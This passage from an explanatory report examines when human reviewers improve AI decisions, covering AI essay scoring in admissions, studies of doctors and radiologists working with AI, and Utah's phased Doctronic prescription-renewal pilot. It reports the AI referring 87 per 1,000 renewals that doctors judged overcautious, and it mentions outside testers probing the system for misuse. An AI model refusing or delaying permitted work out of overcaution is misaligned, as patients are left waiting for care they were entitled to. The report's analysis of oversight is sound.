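If the human reader makes a large error, the gap between the scores will alert the staff. Applicants know from the university's announcement that an AI scores their essays, but the FAQs mention no way for them to see or appeal the scores.

### North Carolina and Caltech

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill was less open at first. In January 2025 its student newspaper, the *Daily Tar Heel*, reported that the university was using AI to evaluate the grammar and style of applicants' essays. After applicants and parents complained, the university updated its admissions website to say that AI programs provide "data points" about essays and transcripts, and that trained people evaluate every application comprehensively. Formally, this is decision support, much as at Virginia Tech. But a reader who sees a number for writing style may give it too much weight, and the university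 does not bring in a second person when two scores differ.

Caltech uses AI to gather evidence about applicants who submit a research project. An AI voice interviews them on video about their work, and faculty and admissions officers then review the recording. The Los Angeles Times' *AI is scoring college essays and conducting interviews* (2026) reports that the tool helped screen about 10% of recent early applicants. Reviewers can see when the software misunderstands an answer or asks a confused question. The applicant also knows what went wrong, so they have something specific to complain about.

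Other universities have kept people in all these roles, even with very many applicants. UCLA receives more than 145,000 first-year applications, and two of its more than 300 readers evaluate each student. The University of Michigan hires 125 to 150 part-time readers for $500,000 a year, according to Higher Ed Dive's *3 admissions experts on why they require — or nixed — supplemental essays*. Michigan receives more than 115,000 applications, so the readers cost a little over $4 per application.

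### Direct admission

A university can also remove the reader without using AI. In direct admission, it publishes a grade threshold and admits every student who meets it. Texas A&M University, for example, guarantees places to students in the top 10% of their high-school class. Baylor Cain, a student there, told the local television station KXXV that he applied knowing he would get in "because it's automatic" (*Texas A&M acceptance rates drop as student applications see a surge*). Another student, Fernando Matas, had no such guarantee and started on the waiting list.

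The Texas rule is approve-only automation, unlike the screens Dawes described, provided people still consider students who miss the threshold. An applicant whose grades fell during a year of illness would miss the guaranteed place but could still explain the illness to a human reader.

Errors are also easier to find, because a student who knows the rule and their own class rank can check whether the university applied it correctly and cite both when asking for a correction. No applicant to St George's could have done that. The remaining disputes are about the rule itself. A student just outside the top 10% at a demanding school may be better prepared than one just inside it elsewhere. And if the class does not grow, every guaranteed place leaves one fewer for the applicants whom human reviewers compare.

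A guarantee of admission might encourage applications from students who would have assumed they had no chance. More applications may not lead to more enrolled students, because admitted students still have to pay for university and may prefer a different one. Texas A&M's rising application numbers are not enough to separate these effects. Researchers could separate them by telling a random half of eligible students about their guaranteed place, then counting how many in each half applied and how many enrolled.

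### Rejection by software alone

There appears to be no documented case from 2026 of a university letting AI reject applicants without a person seeing the file. The universities that have publicly explained their systems, including Syracuse University, Georgia Tech and the University of Pennsylvania, say that people make the admissions decisions. Higher Ed Dive's *Syracuse University adds AI review to undergraduate admissions* quotes the dean of admissions as saying that "AI does not admit or deny any student". Syracuse, one of the latest to adopt AI, uses it for the "first review" of transcripts. The software converts grades to a common scale and drafts a short summary, and readers can ask it questions about the file.

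These descriptions come from the universities themselves, and a university that had automated its rejections would have little reason to advertise it. Troy Lowry, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of AI and Admissions*, a post for the Law School Admission Council, writes that many AI tools sort candidates into "accept" and "reject" piles, but he names no school that uses one. Such sorting isn't automatic rejection if a person then reads the "reject" pile properly, though the four-minute checks at Texas show how brief that reading can be.

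Software that looks for AI-written essays may come closer to rejecting people. Suslova (2026) reports in *How universities spot AI-generated content* that universities run applications through such detectors, although admissions officers also read the essays. She writes that in the UK, a false declaration about using AI can lead to immediate rejection, often without a detailed explanation. Charles Murphy, who directs admissions at Rice University, distrusts the detectors because they can flag honest work. If a detector wrongly flagged one honest essay in ten, 100 of every 1,000 applicants who wrote their own essays would be wrongly suspected. An admissions officer might clear most of them, but the others, if given no explanation, would not know there was an accusation to answer.

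## Doctors, AI models and the two combined

Universities that use a human reviewer alongside admissions software hope the two together will decide better than either would alone. Researchers have tested this idea more thoroughly in medicine than in admissions, because they can give the same X-ray or case history to a doctor, a model, and a doctor who can see the model's answer.

A doctor using an AI model can be more accurate than the doctor alone but less accurate than the model alone. Suppose the doctor alone is right in 70% of cases, the model alone in 90%, and the doctor using the model in 80%. A hospital that must have a doctor decide will compare the 80% with the 70%, but one that is considering removing the doctor has to compare it with the 90%.

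### The GPT-4 diagnosis trial

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, alongside their usual references, while the others had only the references. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

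The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (the 95% interval is −4 to 8 points). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

That last figure is imprecise because it comes from three runs on six cases, and the interval for the model's lead over doctors working without it runs from 2 to 30 points. The researchers had refined their prompt for the model, while the doctors wrote their own. Nine of the 25 doctors in the GPT-4 group had used such a model at most once. The scoring also rewarded thorough lists, so doctors who recognised the disease but wrote down few findings lost points.

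Goh and colleagues warned against treating the result as a case for diagnosis without doctors. Clinicians had already examined each patient and selected the facts for the summary, so the 92% measures reasoning from a well-prepared file. The figure is also dated, because the trial took place in late 2023 and GPT-4 is several generations old. A newer model would probably do better alone, but that would not by itself make doctors better at using it.

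Access to the same model did help in another trial. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to treat patients in five written cases, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without. This shows that a model can improve a doctor's answers, but not whether a doctor and a model together do better than the model alone.

### Radiologists given AI predictions

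*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, August 2026 version, first circulated in 2023) reports a larger experiment that looked more closely at how experts use an AI's predictions. In it, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. They read some X-rays alone, some with the AI's probability of disease, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. The AI was trained on about 250,000 X-rays but did not have access to the clinical history.

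Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the combined judgment of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer. They measured accuracy as the chance that a reader gives a diseased case a higher probability of disease than a healthy one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect reader. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's prediction and the radiologist's would have scored 0.88.

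When the radiologists could see the AI's estimates, their own moved about 18% closer to them, but their average accuracy did not improve and they took 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%. They therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, but they combined it badly with the AI's prediction.

The average combines two opposite effects. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion ("automation neglect"). They also treated the prediction as independent of their own opinion, although both came partly from the same image.

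This second mistake can turn a helpful prediction into a harmful one, whereas automation neglect alone would only reduce the AI's benefit. Suppose a shadow on the lung justifies odds of 2 to 1 that the patient is ill, and neither the radiologist nor the AI has noticed anything else. The odds should stay at 2 to 1 after the radiologist sees the AI's answer. A radiologist who treats that answer as independent evidence counts the shadow twice, multiplying the odds to 4 to 1.

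Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read each X-ray, given the AI's prediction and the cost of the radiologist's time. If a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. If it cost far more, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Very few cases should go to a radiologist with AI help. Where AI help improved the radiologists' work, the AI did even better alone, and where the AI was uncertain, the radiologists did better than the AI.

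This is a calculation from experimental data, and no hospital in the study assigned patients this way. Radiologists might read differently if they knew the AI had kept the easy cases. The conclusion also assumes that radiologists keep making these mistakes. If they combined the evidence correctly, they should see the AI's prediction much more often. People in other experiments make at least the first mistake. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), for example, reports that people give AI advice too little weight.

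### Across 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever was stronger alone, the people or the AI.

The researchers expressed the differences in standard deviations to compare tasks scored in different ways. A positive number in the table means the combination beat the better of the two working alone.

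| Experiments included | Combination against the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| People stronger than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI stronger than the people | −0.54 |

The last two rows matter most for this decision, because organisations usually consider removing the reviewer once the AI performs better than the reviewer. Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues that show the pattern. The AI was right 73% of the time in both. People identified 81% of bird photographs correctly alone and 90% with the AI. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging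 when to trust the AI.

The baseline is demanding because it is the better of two measured scores. The better score tends to be the luckier one, so a small part of the shortfall may be an artefact. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and to the AI in advance. Those combinations did slightly better than the baseline, but there were too few to be sure.

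Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same 74 papers, offers a possible reason. In most of the experiments, participants never found out whether they had been right, so they could not learn when the AI was reliable. Where participants received both feedback and explanations, the combinations tended to outperform both the human alone and the AI alone. Explanations without feedback were associated with worse results. These comparisons are between different experiments, so other differences between them may explain the pattern. Still, a reviewer who never learns how cases turned out is in the same position as most of these participants.

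### Trials with real patients

The best evidence from patients is more favourable to the combination. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, and only those that scored 10 went to two radiologists, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read the rest.

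Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, sets out the results.

| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group also required 44% less reading. AusDoc's headline about interval cancers, which appear between screenings, overstates the result. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the uncertainty range includes an 18% increase, so the trial established only that the AI-supported system was no worse on this measure. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the additional cancers detected would never have caused harm.

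During a colonoscopy, software can mark possible growths on the screen while the doctor is looking. Sánchez describes a trial with 685 patients in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%.

None of these trials tested the AI alone. MASAI shows that one radiologist with AI can replace two radiologists for most women, but it doesn't show that the remaining radiologist adds anything to what the AI would do alone. Nobody can test the colonoscopy software alone, because a doctor has to move the camera and remove any growths.

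Sánchez suggests why doctors gained from AI here but not in Goh's trial. A radiologist can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making one, so a doctor can't easily tell a good suggestion from a plausible mistake. No trial has tested this explanation directly. It would also fit the two Cabrera tasks, because a person can see whether a photograph matches a bird but has little evidence for judging whether a review is fake.

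### Automation bias in radiology

Automation bias is hard to see when the machine is right, so Dratsch, Chen and colleagues deliberately included wrong suggestions in their study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions they said came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

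| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The size of the effect cannot be applied directly to a clinic, because the researchers had invented the AI's suggestions, a 30% error rate is high, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. Some of the 12 images may also have been harder, and there were no readings without a suggestion to check this against.

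*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study of brain scans, found that experience protected readers more fully from the AI's errors. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63.3% without the AI. The most experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both with and without it.

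An AI can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers caught a median of 71% of certain cancers without AI, but 39% when they used an AI that had failed to mark them. Training does not fully prevent reviewers from being misled. In another trial, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model's advice contained planted errors. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it does not show how the participants would have done without the course.

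These results can be compatible with those of Agarwal and colleagues, whose radiologists trusted the AI too little, because a reader can give a machine too little weight on average and still abandon a correct opinion in some cases. The settings also differed. Dratsch's readers had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row and received a single category, while Agarwal's received a probability. Dratsch has proposed showing probabilities and making users feel accountable for their decisions as safeguards, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*. The evidence from Vaccaro and colleagues gives little reason to expect that showing probabilities alone would help much.

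People may also want the power to change a machine's answer even if they can't use that power well. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe a 2021 experiment in which they asked 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, to predict from short profiles how other people had done in a maths test. The students could take advice from a statistical model or from other people. The two sources gave almost identical estimates, and the students knew that both were equally accurate on average.

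When the students had to accept the advice unchanged, 66% chose the model. When they could adjust it, the share rose by 7 points. They were also more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They corrected large errors less often than small ones, and by smaller amounts. The students were not experts, and the stakes were low. Still, oversight made the model more acceptable without improving the results, which weakens the case for using public acceptance as evidence that review works.

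### When a reviewer lowers the error rate

Whether a reviewer improves a machine's decisions depends on three numbers. The machine errs at rate *e*. The reviewer catches and corrects a share *c* of those errors, and wrongly overturns a share *w* of the outputs that were correct. After review, the errors that remain are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer introduced:

error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

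Review therefore lowers the error rate only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *w*, which means the machine's error rate, *e*, has to be above *w* ÷ (*c* + *w*).

For a reviewer who catches half of the machine's errors (*c* = 0.5) and wrongly overturns one correct output in fifty (*w* = 0.02), the threshold is 0.02 ÷ 0.52, or about 3.8%. The table shows the outcomes for 10,000 cases.

| Machine's error rate | Machine's errors | Errors the reviewer corrects | Errors the reviewer adds | Errors after review |
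|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 250 | 190 | 440 (4.4%) |
| 3.85% | 385 | 192 | 192 | 385 (3.85%) |
| 2% | 200 | 100 | 196 | 296 (about 3%) |

The same reviewer, performing equally well, makes the first machine's results more accurate but the third's less accurate. At a 2% error rate there are 49 correct outputs for every wrong one, so the reviewer wrongly overturns more correct outputs than they catch errors, even if they rarely misjudge a correct one. To break even, they could wrongly overturn at most about one correct output in a hundred. Reviewers therefore have to become more selective about what they overturn as a machine improves, or they start to make its results worse.

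The AI had a 27% error rate in both of Cabrera's tasks, so the different results came entirely from *c* and *w*. For birds, the error rate fell by 17 points to 10%, so people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors, or 63%. For hotel reviews, the error rate rose to 31% because people added more errors than they removed.

In Dratsch's experiment, the very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5% of the AI's wrong suggestions and gave a wrong rating for 17.7% of the right ones. As a rough estimate, their review would therefore reduce errors only if the AI was wrong in more than 28% of cases. The threshold is about 43% for the moderately experienced readers and 51% for the inexperienced ones. The thresholds in real screening are probably lower, because a rating one category away from the correct one counted as an error even where it would have led to the same care.

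### Unequal harms and the cost of waiting

The calculation so far treats all errors as equally bad. A missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary second scan, and the choices of the radiologists in Agarwal's study implied that a false alarm was about half as bad as a missed diagnosis. The calculation can account for this by weighting each error the reviewer catches or adds by the harm it would cause.

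At the 2% error rate, the reviewer corrected 100 errors and added 196. If a missed diagnosis is twice as harmful as a false alarm, and the reviewer corrected only missed diagnoses and added only false alarms, review prevents 200 units of harm and causes 196, so it is just worthwhile. If the machine instead made only false alarms and the reviewer added only missed diagnoses, the machine error rate above which review is worthwhile would rise from 3.8% to about 7.4%. A hospital could therefore sensibly have people check one kind of output and not the other, which is the reasoning behind approve-only automation.

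Review delays every patient, including the great majority whose output was correct. With the 5% machine, review prevents 60 errors in 10,000 cases, or one for every 167 patients who wait. That is worthwhile if the delay is an hour for a routine scan, but it may not be if 167 people go without blood-pressure tablets for four days to spare one of them a minor mistake.

The reviewer's time also has a cost, which Agarwal and colleagues put at about $10 per patient, or roughly $1,700 for each error prevented. Whether review is worth that much depends on how serious the errors are, which can range from a misspelt label to a missed cancer.

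Software can reduce some delays while leaving treatment decisions to doctors. Sánchez describes a trial at four stroke centres of software that detected blocked arteries on brain scans and alerted the treatment team through a messaging system. The software cut the time to the start of clot removal by about 11 minutes, and doctors still decided whom to treat. The trial covered 243 treated patients, too few to show whether they recovered better.

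### Why the two rates are rarely known

Hospitals often know how frequently doctors disagree with an AI, but that number combines good overrides with bad ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans in a hospital system that introduced an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected only 12%.

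The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. The override rate is consistent with both explanations. If 12 of every 100 reported clots are false alarms, a radiologist who correctly rejects only those 12 has the same override rate as one who dangerously rejects 12 real clots and accepts all the false alarms. Patient mortality did not change, which is mildly reassuring, but deaths from all causes are an insensitive measure of misread scans.

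Separating *c* from *w* requires knowing the correct answer both in cases where the person and the machine agreed and in cases where they differed. Finding it may take a panel of experts or months of follow-up. Ordinary records are a poor substitute because doctors tend to order the confirming test only when they already suspect something. Research on judges' overrides of risk scores has a similar gap. More accurate machines also require more cases, because they make fewer errors to study. Estimating *c* to within 5 percentage points takes about 380 machine errors, which means some 19,000 cases with known answers if the machine errs in 2% of them.

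A hospital could plant known errors among the real cases, much as Dratsch did, and count how many the reviewers catch. This is quicker, but reviewers who often see errors may look harder than those who almost never see one. The rates also change with workload, the kind of error and practice, and *c* may fall if doctors lose skills they no longer use.

Working conditions matter too. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in psychology and computer science to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases and the AI's known weaknesses. Faas and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work: the reviewer must have the power to intervene,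 enough knowledge to recognise an error, control over their own actions (for instance, by not being exhausted) and the motivation to do the job properly. A reviewer without the first two reviews in name only, and *c* will be close to zero even if the approval form records a review.

### Errors that cluster

The formula uses averages, but a machine's errors are seldom spread evenly. Suppose the machine with the 2% error rate makes 150 of its 200 errors in 1,000 cases that it marks as uncertain, and the other 50 in the remaining 9,000. If the reviewer checks all 10,000 cases, the total rises from 200 to 296, as before. If the reviewer checks only the uncertain cases, catching 75 errors and adding 17, the total falls to 142, more than a quarter below what the machine produces alone.

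Escalation relies on this arithmetic and resembles the division of work that Agarwal and colleagues recommend. It works only if the machine's uncertainty predicts its mistakes well, because an error made with full confidence never reaches the person.

It also assumes that the reviewer still catches half of the errors in the difficult cases. That may be optimistic when the person and the machine work from the same evidence, since a blurred X-ray is hard for both to read. If *c* dropped to 0.1 in the uncertain group, the reviewer would catch 15 errors and add 17.

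Errors can also cluster, for example after a faulty software update. A machine that is right 98% of the time over a year might get nearly everything wrong for one afternoon. A reviewer who adds a few errors on ordinary days could be well worth having that afternoon, provided they notice the problem and can stop the system.

People who see one case at a time can miss a large and lasting failure. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns doctors of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, Sánchez reports, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had been free to ignore any alert, but researchers exposed the problem by comparing thousands of alerts with the patients' eventual diagnoses. A hospital can make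 that comparison whether or not a doctor reviews every case.

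## AI prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing whether doctors can reduce their review of an AI system that renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions such as high blood pressure. The system belongs to Doctronic, a telehealth company. The plan begins with a doctor approving every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. If the results are good enough, the AI will later send renewals by itself, and doctors will review a sample afterwards.

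### How a renewal works

The steps come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which carries signatures from October 2025 despite being titled a draft. An example would be a woman in a rural county who takes lisinopril for her blood pressure and has no refills left.

Doctronic first has to tell the patient that she is dealing with an AI, how it will use her data and where she can complain. An outside company verifies her identity, partly so that she cannot collect extra tablets through several accounts. She then photographs her pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose and compares the patient's name with her verified identity.

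Next, the system looks her up in Surescripts, a network that holds records of the medicines pharmacies have dispensed. If the records show a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over the case. Otherwise the AI asks how she takes the drug, what she takes it for and whether it still works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines and supplements, allergies, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests that are due.

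If the patient's answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days, and the pharmacist receives a prescription marked as AI-generated. If the answers conflict, suggest a complication or fall outside the guidelines, the case goes to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any time, and the pharmacist can send the prescription back to one. The AI may not start a new drug or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

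On clinical questions, the software can approve a renewal by itself but cannot deny one. However, if it cannot read the label in the patient's photograph or match the name, it turns the patient away without human review and gives them an email address for technical support.

The list of eligible drugs has about 190 entries, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and inhalers. It excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. Some drugs on the list can do serious harm, such as the blood thinner apixaban. The state has since removed the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and a headache pill containing the sedative butalbital.

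### The legal waiver

Utah normally lets only licensed people prescribe. In 2024 its legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily set aside a rule for one company if the licensing agency agrees. Under the 12-month Doctronic agreement, the AI may authorise a Utah pharmacist to renew prescriptions, and the state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to treat this as unlicensed practice.

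The division also promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. This promise probably matters most in the later phases, when doctors review few cases, because a doctor who reviews a case is more than the named prescriber.

The promise weakens one of the state's main assurances. As of late October 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a licensed physician's name appears on every renewal, so "there is an accountable practitioner behind every order". It adds that the licensing standards for those professionals are unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with the signed agreement. An injured patient can still sue the doctor, but a doctor who signs hundreds of renewals without looking at them has less reason to fear losing their licence.

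### Three phases of review

| Phase | What doctors review | Patients, in the signed agreement | Type of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it | First 250 | Human in the loop |
| Two | Every renewal, after the AI has sent it | Next 1,000 | Autonomous decision, full audit |
| Three | 5–10% of renewals each month | Everyone after that | Autonomous decision, sample audit |

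Early news reports often left out phase one, in which a doctor approved every renewal. In January 2026, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described the AI as renewing prescriptions "without physician involvement", although the same article mentioned that doctors were reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) was clearer that people would oversee the early renewals. Six months later, with the pilot still in phase one, Constantin (2026) repeated the mistake in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, writing of an AI renewing prescriptions without a doctor.

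Reports also disagreed about what the number 250 refers to. In the signed agreement, it means the first 250 patients in total, whatever drugs they take. The state later changed this. According to the FAQ, each group of medications now advances separately, once patients have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. A patient who renews three drugs can therefore count three times.

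The FAQ does not define the groups. The drug list has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and women's health drugs. If these classes are the groups, doctors will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list can leave phase one.

The agreement's 12-month term ended in October 2026. The state can extend it, but according to the FAQ, this requires a decision by the office. By December 2026 there appeared to be no public announcement of an extension or of a move to phase two. As far as the public record shows, Doctronic's AI has never renewed a prescription in Utah without a doctor's approval.

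### The results to May 2026

In May, the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives them as percentages and describes the sample as small. Converted to rates per 1,000 requests, the results are as follows.

| What happened | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
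| First doctor wanted more information, but the second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Neither doctor found renewal appropriate on the information gathered | 22 |
| **AI passed the case to a doctor** | **280** |
| Doctor agreed with this | 193 |
| Doctor considered it overcautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, and at least one of two doctors agreed with 97%. The 97% is somewhat biased in the AI's favor, because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed, not the 655 the first had approved. The second review could therefore only raise the agreement rate.

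The second doctors' answers also suggest that some of the doubts were justified. The first doctors wanted more information in 9% of the cases where the AI recommended renewal. A second doctor reviewed those cases, and about a third still did not pass. If the first doctors had queried cases at random, the second doctors should have objected to only about 9% of them. Knowing that a colleague had already objected may have made the second doctors more cautious, which would explain part of the difference.

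If the AI and the doctors behaved in phase two as they did before, out of every 1,000 requests, 65 that a doctor would have held for more information would go straight to the pharmacy, and a doctor would review them only afterwards. In the second doctors' judgment, about 43 of those patients would avoid an unnecessary delay and 22 would get a renewal that still needed a closer look.

The 87 overcautious referrals also made patients wait for a doctor, who thought the AI could have approved the renewal. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. But state officials, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Tuning would also weaken the evidence from phase one, because doctors would have checked a more cautious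 system than the one that later operated on its own.

### What agreement with doctors leaves out

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Matching that rate is a fair test of whether the AI behaves like these doctors, but it does not show whether patients are healthier.

The doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the woman taking lisinopril forgot to mention that she had fainted the week before, and the AI did not ask, the doctor would not know either, and both could wrongly agree to the renewal. The results measured agreement at the time of the request, not whether patients' blood pressure stayed under control or whether they ended up in hospital.

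The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, which wants the pilot to move forward. Even honest reviewers can miss a machine's errors when they expect it to be right, as the mammography experiments showed. The state has since started an independent review.

Doctronic's earlier evidence has similar limits. Its application to the state cited a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations in which its AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study, and treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81% of cases, so in many of the others the AI and the doctor must have agreed on treatment without agreeing on the disease.

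The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months after the launch, reported no robust evidence of benefit because the state had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. The state had heard anecdotally that patients liked the 24-hour service and the choice of languages.

### What 250 cases without a serious error can show

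The same status page lists no reports of serious safety incidents. According to the page, outside testers found weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system, although safeguards stopped it from issuing controlled drugs. Suppose phase one ends with the best possible record, and doctors find no serious error in 250 renewals.

An AI that made a serious error in 1% of cases could still produce that record. Each renewal would have a 99% chance of being handled without a serious error, so the chance of 250 in a row would be 0.99^250, or about 8%.

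To find the highest error rate that is still plausible, statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time. If *p* is the error rate:

(1 − *p*)²⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1.2%

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of clean cases.

| Cases with no serious error | Highest error rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
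| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 (phases one and two together) | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The true rate may be far below 1.2%, but 250 cases are too few to show that. If Doctronic handled 100,000 renewals a year, a 1.2% rate would mean 1,200 serious errors annually. A pilot of this size could not support Oskowitz's claim to Politico, reported by Becker's Hospital Review, that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

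A threshold that applies to all drugs together can miss a high error rate in one group. Under the original rule, perhaps only ten of the first 250 patients would have been taking blood thinners. By the same calculation, ten clean renewals are compatible with a serious error rate as high as 26%. If the state treats blood thinners as a group under the new rule, they need 250 clean renewals of their own, which lowers that limit to 1.2%.

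All of this assumes that the reviewing doctors recognise every serious error. A lack of reported harm is weaker evidence, because in phase one a doctor can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the patient. In its own analysis of cases where its AI and the doctors disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most.

In phase three, doctors would be slow to detect problems. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 renewals in a month and ten contain serious errors. If doctors review 5% of the renewals, they have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the errors. If they review 10%, the chance is about 65%. Errors in the renewals they don't review would be found only if a pharmacist noticed, a patient complained or someone was hurt.

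### The medical board's demand

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. They warned that without one, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

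The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that the office could cancel the pilot at any time. They also objected that board members had written the letter outside a public meeting. The board is only advisory, so it could not stop the pilot itself.

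The state was right that a doctor's approval made phase one safer, but this answered only part of the board's complaint. Its objection applies mainly to phase two, when the agreement would remove that approval.

In May, Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, backed the board's demand for a suspension. The board did not get the suspension, but it now has a working group that discusses new proposals with the state. The first company to consult the board before approval let it help choose the reviewing doctor.

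### The state's comparison with ordinary renewals

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) set out the state's case for continuing. Failure to take prescribed medicine is associated with about 125,000 deaths and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable spending a year in the United States. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a new patient can wait weeks or months for an appointment, which an AI could cut to minutes.

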